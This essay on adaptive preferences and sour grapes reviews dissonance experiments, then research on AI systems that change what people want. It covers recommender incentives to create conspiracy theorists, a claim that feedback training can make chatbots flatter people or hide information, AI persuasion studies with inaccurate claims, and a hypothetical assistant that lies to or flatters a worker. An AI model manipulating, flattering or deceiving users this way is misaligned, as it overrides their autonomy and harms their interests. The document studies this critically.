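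In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, researchers gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. It began with a forecast supposedly made by a group of experts. The forecast had five versions, ranging from one in which Al Gore won by 51 per cent to 43 to one in which George W. Bush won by the same margin. People then rated how desirable a Gore presidency and a Bush presidency would be for them.

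Republicans rated a Bush presidency as more desirable the more likely the forecast made it, and they rated a Gore presidency higher when they read that Bush would probably lose. Democrats also rated a Gore presidency lower when it seemed unlikely, and they showed a weaker tendency to rate Bush higher when he seemed likely to win. People who had no party or hadn't decided showed no reliable change.

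In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing. The change was either a rise or a cut, and either very large or very small. Students rated a very large cut as less desirable when it was unlikely. They also rated a very large rise as less undesirable when it was likely, which the researchers called a "sweet lemon". Likelihood did not affect their ratings of very small changes.

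This is better evidence for Elster than the free-choice experiments are, because the students had no decision to justify. It also counts against a prediction that Kay and colleagues drew from theories of scarcity, that people should want a thing more as it becomes less available. If that were right, the students would have rated the large tuition cut most highly when it was least likely.

But the changes were modest. Students always preferred lower fees to higher ones, and party loyalty had a far larger effect on people's ratings of the candidates than the forecasts did. In Elster's notation, there is no sign that

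lower fees ≻ higher fees

ever became its reverse, or even indifference. People who would have been very disappointed by an outcome expected to be somewhat less disappointed. An ordinal utilitarian would say that nothing had happened.

The sweet lemons finding is also a problem for Elster, who associated upgrading with deliberate character planning. The students upgraded a fee increase that nobody had asked them to like, and probably few of them did so on purpose while filling in a questionnaire.

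Some students may have minded the rise less because of information in the questionnaire, not because they were relieving their frustration. The questionnaire attributed the estimate to Stanford's trustees and mentioned the university's economic situation, so a student who read that a large rise was 80 per cent likely might reasonably infer that the university needed the money. A similar problem affects the election survey, as Kay and colleagues acknowledged, because a candidate who is likely to win is also popular, and people may be influenced by what others think.

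Both of those studies concern things that people only expected. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies that compared people's attitudes before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force, and people in Ontario did the same with a restriction on smoking. They had known for some time that these rules were coming and presumably learned little about them on the first day, so it is harder to explain the change in attitudes as learning. The change fits Elster's idea that losing an option itself affects what people want.

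### Failing a practice test

Unlike the fox, none of these voters or students had tried to get something and failed. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied failure directly in six experiments with 1,304 people (Pedersen 2020, *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, Norwegian School of Economics). They explained in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* that they wanted to decide between two proverbs. People who fail should value success more if the grass is always greener on the other side, and less if the grapes are sour.

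In most of the experiments, researchers gave people a practice round of a cognitive test and told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. The participants then predicted how happy they would feel if they got a top score in the real test. Those who believed they had done badly predicted less happiness. Because the feedback was random, this shows that failure itself made success look less attractive, and not that less able people cared less about the test to begin with.

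The researchers also let people succeed. Those who had "failed" the practice round had predicted that a top score would make them less happy than it would make others, but when they got one, they were as happy as anyone else.

That makes them look like the fox with a false belief. They had misjudged how good success would feel, and there is little sign that they had lost the capacity to enjoy it. Their preference would fail Bovens's test of putting the grapes within reach, and it may be closer to what Elster called wishful thinking than to an adaptive preference. The mistake would still matter, because a student who wrongly expects no pleasure from a good degree may not apply for one.

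The participants could also still reach the goal, since they had failed only a practice round. They may have been protecting themselves against a second disappointment, whereas the fox had given up.

In *Why do we give up so easily?*, an earlier article about Sjåstad's work, Folkestad reported that highly motivated people didn't show the reaction. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kay and colleagues that only people who cared about an outcome rationalised it. The difference may be that a voter who cares about a national election can do almost nothing about it, while someone who cares about a test can try harder next time. If so, caring about something leads to sour grapes mainly when people see no way of getting it, as Elster would expect. But nobody designed these experiments to test that explanation.

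### People who forget that they chose

None of this shows whether people know what is happening to them. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001), the Harvard psychologists Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues used Brehm's design to study people with amnesia, who can't form lasting memories of what they have just done. People with amnesia changed their evaluations as much as other people did, and so did people with normal memories who had to do a distracting task at the same time. The researchers concluded that such changes can be fairly automatic, and that a choice can affect people without their remembering it or thinking about how it conflicts with their tastes.

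This would strongly support Elster if the original free-choice design were sound, because someone who can't remember choosing a print can hardly be carrying out a plan to like it more. But Chen and Risen's criticism applies fully here. A person with amnesia still has tastes, and if she prefers Monet to Kandinsky, she will probably choose the Monet and later rank it higher, whether or not she remembers choosing it. The artefact would therefore appear equally in people with and without amnesia, which is what Lieberman and colleagues found.

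A later study, *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that preferences changed only for items that people correctly remembered having chosen or rejected. If that is right, the process is less automatic than the Harvard group thought.

Preferences could still change without the person noticing. *Cognitive Dissonance*, the Paris Brain Institute's summary of that research, describes people as recalling their past choices and then unknowingly modifying their preferences. The journalist who talked herself out of wanting to work for the national paper clearly remembered that it had turned her down, so remembering the event that started a change is not evidence against Elster's account.

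*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports that infants who couldn't yet talk also came to avoid what they hadn't chosen, based on seven free-choice experiments with 189 infants. These infants weren't acting on second-order desires, so at least some preferences can shift after a choice without character planning. This doesn't show that adults' preferences usually shift in the same way.

### Essays in 39 laboratories

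Psychologists have also studied dissonance by asking people to argue for something they oppose. According to the usual theory, a student who freely agrees to write in favour of higher fees feels dissonance and reduces it by coming to favour them. A student who is made to write the same essay can blame the experimenter, so she should change her mind less.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on an experiment from 1983 with only ten people in each condition, which had found an enormous effect of 2.40 standard deviations. The new study recruited 4,898 participants, and the main comparison used 3,822 of them. Most wrote about a proposed rise in tuition fees, and afterwards rated their support for it from 1 to 9:

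| What the students did | Average support afterwards |
|---|---|
| Argued for the unpopular policy, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for the unpopular policy, on instruction | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, after a reminder that they could refuse | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse but did not measurably change their opinions (the effect was −0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Arguing for the policy changed their opinions by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with writing about something else.

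Some critics replied that students who had merely received instructions still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and other members of the team answered in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in that condition, and that the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. The team members agreed that they hadn't disproved cognitive dissonance, since they had tested only one way of producing it.

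The replication doesn't test sour grapes either, because nobody in it lost an option or failed to get something they wanted. It matters for Elster's account because he used Festinger's mechanism as an example of the kind of drive he had in mind, and one of the main sources of evidence for that mechanism now looks much weaker than it did in 1983.

Another result casts doubt on the idea that people change their attitudes to relieve discomfort. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But among those who had been reminded that they could refuse, the ones who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, and discomfort didn't explain the change in attitudes. This is only a correlation, and the strongest opponents may have felt worst from the start. Still, if people have a drive to reduce frustration,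 we might have expected clearer evidence of it here.

The study also bears on Elster's worry, in his criticism of Habermas, that people might come to believe what they say in public merely to relieve dissonance. These students spent up to five minutes listing arguments for a policy they disliked and ended up slightly less opposed to it. They may have been relieving discomfort, or they may have found some of their own arguments convincing. Even with thousands of participants, Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule out either explanation, so Elster's question about why such people change their minds remains open.

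### The swapped photographs

In all these experiments, researchers changed people's circumstances and observed what they came to want. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers instead mislead people about their own preferences.

In a typical version, someone looks at photographs of two faces and points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter hands it over and asks why they chose it. On some trials, he uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People often don't notice, and explain why they preferred a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier. They sometimes mention a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face has.

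Their preferences can then change to fit the explanation. When people later see the same pair of faces, they are more likely to choose the one the experimenter had falsely told them they preferred, and they rate it as more attractive. Chen and Risen's artefact can't explain this. If the original choice revealed a preference, it was for the other face, so people with stable tastes should choose that face again.

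These aren't cases of sour grapes, since both faces were equally available and nobody had any frustration to relieve. The preferences are also slight, about strangers' faces, and it would be rash to assume that the same trick could change a person's religion or career. But here one person deliberately gives another a preference. The second person neither directs the change nor notices it, and will probably mention the earrings if asked why they like the face.

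## AI systems that change what people want, 2022 to 2026

Recommender systems are software that chooses which videos, songs or posts to show people. The companies that run them can influence millions of people at once without intending to, whereas an experimenter who swaps photographs has to fool people one at a time. These systems infer what people like from what they click on, but clicking also changes what people like. Suppose a man watches one video about restoring old knives and the system shows him ten more. A month later he may be an enthusiast, and the system's prediction that he likes such videos will have come true partly because it showed him more of them.

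In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a new science of preference change. They argued that it is futile to build AI that satisfies human preferences as fully as possible without acknowledging that AI can alter those preferences.

### Preferences about how preferences change

People can care about how their preferences change as well as which ones they end up with. A woman who wishes she liked opera has a second-order desire. She might be glad if a friend took her to performances until she enjoyed them, but annoyed if a streaming service got the same result by slipping arias between the songs she already loved. Her second-order desire is satisfied either way, so it can't explain her annoyance. Franklin and colleagues used the term "preference-change preferences" for wishes about how preferences change.

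They drew partly on Colburn, whom they read as arguing that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people who are unaware of what changed a preference can't correctly understand why they have it. They concluded that learning and character planning are acceptable ways of changing preferences, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

This is looser than Colburn's own view, on which the forgotten photograph of Ben Nevis was not a covert influence, and it would condemn many harmless influences like that one. Asking how people want their preferences to change avoids the problem, since the man who saw the photograph probably doesn't mind pictures giving him ideas.

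In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) held that manipulation needn't be hidden from its target. For example, a man may know that a language app counts his daily streak to keep him practising, and he may welcome or resent this.

Ashton and Franklin criticised engineers who wanted recommender systems to leave people's preferences roughly as they would have been without the system. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A system that preserved this dislike would not help its user. Ashton and Franklin suggested that a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see.

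Ashton and Franklin noticed that a system could get around their proposal by first changing people's second-order desires and then obtaining their sincere consent. For example, a games company might spend a month showing a teenager flattering portraits of people who play all day, and then ask whether he would like to become keener on games. Pettigrew's man in the religious community had a similar problem, because the community had shaped what he wanted to want. Ashton and Franklin left open how easily a recommender system could change second-order desires.

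### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. It cites Elster's 1983 book for its discussion of unintentional preference changes, but focuses mainly on changes that an AI system causes.

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts, ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩. *S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions open to the system. *T* gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and *R* gives each step a numerical reward. They look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. If the system is meant to serve a person, *R* represents what that person wants and stays the same throughout.

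Carroll and colleagues replaced the single reward function with a family of them:

*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩

Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Θ is the set of such states. *T* now gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next θ, so an action can change both what happens to a person and how they judge it.

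In the simplest example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it doesn't, he is his ordinary self. Bob scores the two actions very differently depending on which of these he is:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

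Bob begins as his ordinary self. Over three steps, a system could show him conspiracy theories every time or leave him alone. Which policy scores higher depends on whose judgement the designers use:

| Whose judgement counts | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
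| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Counting Bob's judgement at each moment rewards the system for turning him into a conspiracy theorist, which he didn't want, even though the method sounds respectful. The system loses 100 points on the first step, but the later steps more than make up for it. Over only two steps, the system would do better to leave him alone, which scores 20 points, than to change him, which scores 0.

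Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where a system can change someone permanently. A system that maximises momentary judgements and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change if the changed person's long-run average reward would be higher than any the original person could have had.

### How ordinary training rewards influence

Bob's table matters in practice because some AI systems are trained in a way close to its first row. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train recommender systems adjust them to maximize engagement over time, and users click according to what they want at the time.

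Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgement. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared this method to the last row, in which the system has an incentive to influence Bob even if it acts only once. They thought this could help explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them. The comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, since real developers combine feedback from many people in many moods.

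The middle row looks safest because Bob was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the designers asked him what he wanted, so his original judgement protects him. If he had already been one, the system would have kept him one and drawn him back whenever he began to lose interest. The other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. A system that still went by his original judgement would keep encouraging him.

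Making a system shortsighted doesn't reliably help either. A system that looked only one step ahead and used Bob's present judgement would leave him alone. But it would also serve clickbait, which people click on at once but which later makes them distrust the site. Developers need to look further ahead to see that loss of trust.

In these examples, a system can influence people without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with doing nothing. This definition includes side effects, so it can apply even if the engineer who trained a system on clicks never thought about conspiracy theories.

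This closely resembles the case of the mill owners who drop any charity that is followed by a strike. Elster would have asked how a desire's benefits to someone else could help to produce it. Training provides a mechanism, because it makes a system's behaviour more common when high scores follow it. If conspiracy theorists click more, a system may come to produce conspiracy theorists *because* they click more. This kind of explanation, which Elster found implausible for ancient rulers, is therefore quite reasonable for a recommender system.

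Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the couch with her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want (−100), or leave her in peace (10). Once she is up and energetic, she is glad of the nudges (100) and would hate to go without them (−100). Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of nudging Diana, but no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Elster had similarly concluded that one has to look at how a want arose.

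Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found none satisfactory. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly act. The most cautious, which they proposed, allows a policy only if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as having no system. It protects Bob, but it would also stop Diana's AI personal trainer from ever speaking.

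People's preferences about how their own preferences change could help to separate the two cases. Diana might have installed the trainer because she wanted something to get her off the couch, while Bob never asked anyone to change his mind about the moon landings. The model can't represent such preferences directly, because its reward functions score what the system does and not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested adding scores for such changes. That would help only if the system had not also instilled people's preferences about change.

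### Putting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) aims to govern how preferences change, assuming that AI will inevitably change them. Kanwal and Tran drew on both Franklin and Carroll. They proposed that a system should try to improve people's lives only within certain constraints, including limits on influence, approval in retrospect, and a ban on making people's factual errors worse.

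To limit influence, they compare a person's expected preferences under the system with what those preferences would have been under some baseline. Suppose a woman's support for a political party would have stayed at 50 out of 100, but it rises to 52, then 54, then 56 over three weeks of talking to an assistant. The gaps of 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12, so the system may do this if its total budget is 15, but not if it is 10.

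Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the gap at each step. The cap limits how far someone is from the baseline at any one time, though they describe it as limiting the speed of change. A cap of 5 would forbid the woman's slow drift in its third week but allow a sudden jump of 4 points in an afternoon. The formula also compares averages, so it would miss a system equally likely to push her 20 points up or down.

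The constraint of approval in retrospect is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on the preferences people have at the end of the period. Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist, would approve. The ban on making factual errors worse would protect him if the conspiracy theories are false, but not someone whose taste for long books is replaced by a taste for ten-second videos. Her protection would depend entirely on the limit on influence, and so on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that this choice is a moral one. For a teaching system, they suggest comparing the change with the one a human tutor would cause.

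AI systems that shape what people want also pose a problem for economists, who often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan argues that satisfying these wants isn't equivalent to the flourishing that comes with commitments people have made on good information, endorse on reflection and can still revise. A company could therefore report high customer satisfaction for years without having made anyone's life better.

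Ruan proposes instead to value what people are able to do and be, including their ability to refuse, to leave and to change their aims. Economists could then look at more than satisfaction, for example by asking whether a man who loves his AI companion still has friends he could spend the evening with. But the proposal is entirely conceptual, and the requirement of reflective endorsement has the same problem as Bruckner's test, because a system that can induce a preference may be able to induce the endorsement too.

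### Persuasion on purpose

Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects content. He had no experiments to draw on, but researchers have since run very large ones in which an AI system is explicitly tasked with changing people's minds.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had them discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

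The most persuasive version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's attitudes to policies by 11.76 points on average, and an earlier version shifted them by 8.62. In the study that followed people up, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers intended to change these attitudes.

They also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, it picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least a dozen candidates. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive. The procedure is a deliberate version of the mill owners' habit, since it keeps whatever has worked before.

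Most of the persuasion seems to have come from information. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. But when the newer GPT-4o concentrated on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

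This makes it doubtful that the experiments changed anyone's desires. A woman who comes to support a rent freeze after hearing twenty claims about rents may have wanted cheaper housing all along and changed her mind only about how to get it. If the claims were false, she resembles the fox who wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. She could also say what persuaded her, unlike someone influenced by subliminal advertising.

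Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them:

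| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

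The same researchers also measured a choice. They had AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. A donation shows that, for the moment at least,

giving ≻ keeping the money.

Donating is closer to a preference in Elster's sense than rating a policy is. But many donors presumably already cared about children and needed only a reminder or a reason to think their money would help.

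Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of a conversation's effect on attitudes was gone within a month, so a single conversation is probably a poor way to keep people contented for life. An assistant that someone talks to every day could renew the effect before it faded, but one-off experiments can't show whether it would. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset made to study that possibility, contains more than 30,000 turns of conversation from people who discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks.

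Other experiments measure something closer to people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about fifty people talked to both a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, and rated moral cases before and after. The index of how far their ratings moved in the intended direction was 0.087 with the persuasive chatbot and −0.020 with the neutral one. Two weeks later the figures were 0.158 and 0.030.

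The growth in the effect is odd because the much larger study from 2025 found that effects on attitudes shrink. The later difference was only just statistically significant after the researchers excluded two outliers, so the study needs repeating with more people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used 124 people and a stronger design in one respect. Each person discussed twenty dilemmas with one of two models that had different moral outlooks, so if the two groups move apart, discussion alone can't be the reason. People judged the dilemmas again two weeks later, without any AI.

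Both experiments measured moral judgements, and the researchers deliberately gave the models a direction. A moral judgement probably depends less on facts than an opinion about rent control does, but it isn't a desire. Someone can come to judge that eating meat is wrong and still want a hamburger as much as before.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative conversations with 1,035 people and measured beliefs, such as whether AI can provide emotional support. Participants' ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average. This looks larger than the effects on political attitudes, but the figure counts movement in either direction, including away from the model's position. The researchers measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

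If Elster was right that rulers must hide their aims from their subjects, warning people about a persuader should make them harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that it does. Researchers warned some people about AI persuasion before they talked to a model that argued for a position, and in one study they also told some people the model's motives. The result gives Elster's view some support, although he thought that rulers couldn't aim at such effects at all, and the models in these experiments did have an aim. A simpler explanation is that people may check a persuader's claims more carefully after a warning, as they would if told that a salesman worked on commission.

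A change of mind can also be large and lasting without being bad. *DeliberationBench* (2026) therefore tests whether conversations with AI move people in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. This comparison is sensible for attitudes, but Elster's worry about people giving in to a majority applies to such polls too, so agreement with a poll doesn't guarantee that a new preference is autonomous.

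### Influence without a persuader

Most AI users talk to assistants that haven't been instructed to change their politics. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) included a condition closer to this ordinary use, in which people held spoken conversations with a model that had no instructions to persuade them. Their opinions still changed, while those of people who had no such conversation hardly did. The change was larger among people who had disagreed with the model to begin with, and, judging by the model's instructions, nobody intended it.

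Older evidence comes from social media. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which researchers asked people to give up Facebook before the American elections of 2018. Those who gave it up followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The site had presumably been affecting their political attitudes, though the company may not have wanted to polarise them. In an earlier experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, researchers altered which posts people saw, and the emotions people expressed in their own posts shifted. Neither study measured whether people's desires had changed.

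In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for exchanges that might lead people to misperceive reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They studied the risk of these effects rather than whether people changed. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people discussed their relationships or how to live. Some users asked what to say to a partner or relative, received a complete script and apparently sent it word for word.

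A transcript can't show whether any of these people came to want something different. A man who sends his girlfriend a break-up message that Claude wrote may have wanted for years to leave her. There is also no sign that anyone at Anthropic wanted him to. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. A developer who trained an assistant to earn such ratings would be rewarding it for this kind of influence, even if the developer had never thought about it.

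## Where a desire instilled by a persuader falls

When a persuader sets out to give someone a new desire, that desire could count as adaptive, planned or manipulated, depending on how the persuader went about it. Some desires fit two of these categories, although Elster's summary makes them look separate. Neither Elster nor Colburn discussed desires instilled by an AI system, so the verdicts below extend their tests to new cases, and either might disagree with the results.

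### Six ways to like the night shift

Owen works in a warehouse and prefers day shifts to nights. The company is short of people at night, so it gives the AI assistant that arranges the rota the task of getting workers to like night work. Over six months his ranking changes from

days ≻ nights

to

nights ≻ days.

The assistant could have brought this about in any of six ways, and so could a patient human supervisor:

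- *Closed shifts.* The assistant stops offering Owen day shifts, because its records show that people who can't have them soon stop wanting them. He gets used to nights and loses interest in days.
- *A lie.* Day shifts are available, but the assistant tells him that there are none, and he loses interest just as he would have if it were true.
- *True reasons.* The assistant tells him that nights pay a fifth more and that the bus takes half as long, neither of which he knew.
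- *Flattery.* Owen can switch to days at any time by pressing a button. But every evening the assistant tells him that night workers are the toughest people in the building, and that he is one of the best of them.
- *Help on request.* Owen's wife works nights, and he would like to keep the same hours without minding. He asks the assistant to help him enjoy the work.
- *An ideal.* For months the assistant praises people who can adapt to anything. Owen comes to want to be like that, is annoyed to find that he still prefers days, and trains himself to like nights.

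The last two columns of this table are guesses about how a typical person would react:

| Method | Source of the change | Role of constraint | What Owen is aware of | Does the preference survive disclosure? | Does he endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed shifts | The company's plan, working through his own adaptation | Real; the company imposed it | That he can't have days, but not why | Perhaps | Uncertain |
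| A lie | The company's plan, working through his own adaptation | Only apparent | A false version of his options | Less likely, since he can have days after all | Uncertain |
| True reasons | The assistant's information and his own judgement | None | The reasons and who gave them | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery | The assistant | None | The messages, but perhaps not their effect | Uncertain | Uncertain |
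| Help on request | His own second-order desire, with the assistant's help | None needed | The aim, but perhaps not the methods | Probably | Yes, if he thinks well of the change |
| An ideal | The assistant, then his own deliberate effort | None | His effort, but not why he has the ideal | Only if the ideal does | Yes, but by a standard the assistant gave him |

It matters that the company wanted to change people's tastes. If it had asked only for full night shifts, and training had made flattery more common because flattery filled them, it's possible that nobody would have intended to change what Owen likes. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes to study influence that is non-accidental but not necessarily intentional, so that one account can cover individuals, groups and generative AI. That seems sensible for judging what AI systems do to people. But manipulation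 in Elster's sense is deliberate, so it would not include producing a taste unintentionally, even if Owen had no more say in acquiring that taste than he would have had in acquiring one instilled on purpose.

### Adapting to somebody else's plan

If the company closes the day shifts to Owen, it is acting like the ruler who closed the universities to the poor, and Elster's descriptions of adaptation and manipulation both seem to fit. The company designed the change, but Owen stopped wanting days through the same process that would have worked on him if a fall in orders had ended the day shifts. It therefore seems best to say that his preference is adaptive, because of how it changed, and that the company also manipulated him into it, because it intended the change.

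Elster thought the satisfaction of non-autonomous wants was a poor measure of freedom, wherever the wants came from. Owen's contentment would therefore be equally poor evidence that he is free, whether the company or a fall in orders closed the shifts. But the cause matters a great deal to what the company owes him, since a fall in orders doesn't wrong anybody.

Suppose the company reopens the day shifts a year later and Owen doesn't apply in the first week. This gives the manager little reason to conclude that Owen likes nights and always would have, because resignation can last after its cause is gone. Owen's stated preference would be better evidence once he had worked a few day shifts again.

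Lying is easier for the company, because it doesn't have to close anything. The lie also shows why Elster added a parenthetical qualification to his test of freedom to do otherwise. The test works only if people know that they are free. Owen's belief that he had no other options shaped his preference. An auditor who checked the rota would find that he could have worked days in any week of the year, and might wrongly infer that a lack of options can't have shaped it.

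Unlike the fox who thinks ripe grapes are sour, Owen has no false belief about what night work is like, only about whether he could have avoided it. So telling him the truth may not immediately bring back his old preference. A utilitarian could still discount his contentment because it arose from a false belief, just as Elster let utilitarians discount frustration that comes from false hopes. If the day shifts really were closed, Owen has made no such mistake.

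### True reasons from an indifferent persuader

Owen's preference seems sound if he prefers nights because of the pay and the bus. The bus is just as quick whoever mentions it, so it doesn't matter that he heard about both from an assistant whose task was to change his mind.

A persuader can still mislead Owen by choosing which truths to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even purely informational influences might be manipulative in this way. Its example is nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste. The assistant could tell Owen about the pay and leave out how night work affects sleep. Everything he heard would be true and relevant, but he might change his mind again if he heard the rest.

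The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, would go further. He defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. Suppose the assistant tested a hundred messages and sent Owen the one about the bus only because it had moved the most workers. If flattery had worked better, it would have sent flattery. By Klenk's definition this would be manipulation, even though the assistant told Owen nothing but a useful fact. (He later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", as Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the older word suggested lazy people rather than schemers.)

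Klenk defines manipulative action, and he says that his definition doesn't cover what it is to be manipulated. The company shouldn't run a persuader that will use whatever works, because such a persuader is dangerous, but Owen may still have come out of this encounter with a perfectly good preference.

### What a chance to refuse shows

If the assistant used flattery, manipulation is the only process Elster compared that fits Owen's preference. The preference isn't adaptive, because Owen never lost an option or believed that he had. Nor did he plan it, since he formed no desire about what to want.

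Owen's preference passes the test of freedom to do otherwise, as did that of the salesman's customer, who was free not to buy the car. Owen wants to work nights and knows he is free to do so or not, but this shows only that his preference isn't adaptive.

Elster also used the test to measure freedom. He wrote that, other things being equal, people's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things they want to do, are free to do and are free not to do. Suppose the assistant also flatters Owen into wanting to join the company choir, the company savings scheme and the Sunday litter-pick. All three are voluntary, so by this measure he becomes freer with each new desire. Elster could reject that result, because he thought only autonomous wants should count. But he would then need another way to detect manipulation, and he didn't offer one.

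The company would face the same difficulty if it tried to show that Owen had consented. It could point out that he had the button on his screen for 180 evenings and never pressed it, which is good evidence that nobody forced him and that he wasn't making the best of a lack of day shifts. But because the flattery influenced what he wanted without changing his options, the unpressed button is poor evidence that he came to prefer nights in an acceptable way. A free chance to refuse therefore shows less about consent than it seems to.

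A surgeon may praise a patient's courage for a week until she wants to live up to it, even though she is free to refuse the operation the whole time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, but they agree far less about how to tell whether an influence is manipulative.

The company could learn more by stopping the messages for two months and then asking Owen again. If he chose days, the flattery had probably been sustaining his preference for nights. If he still chose nights, he might have discovered that he likes the quiet, or he might just have got into the habit. His answer would be better evidence than his not pressing the button, though it wouldn't excuse how the company got him to try nights.

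### Help that Owen asked for

Now suppose the assistant sends the same flattering messages because Owen asked for help liking nights and said he would rather not know how it was done.

Colburn considered a similar case in a footnote, and credited it to an anonymous referee. Someone who has failed to change their own desires openly might turn to an expert in covert preference change. Colburn treated this as a form of character planning because the decision to hire the expert would not be covert, even though the techniques would be.

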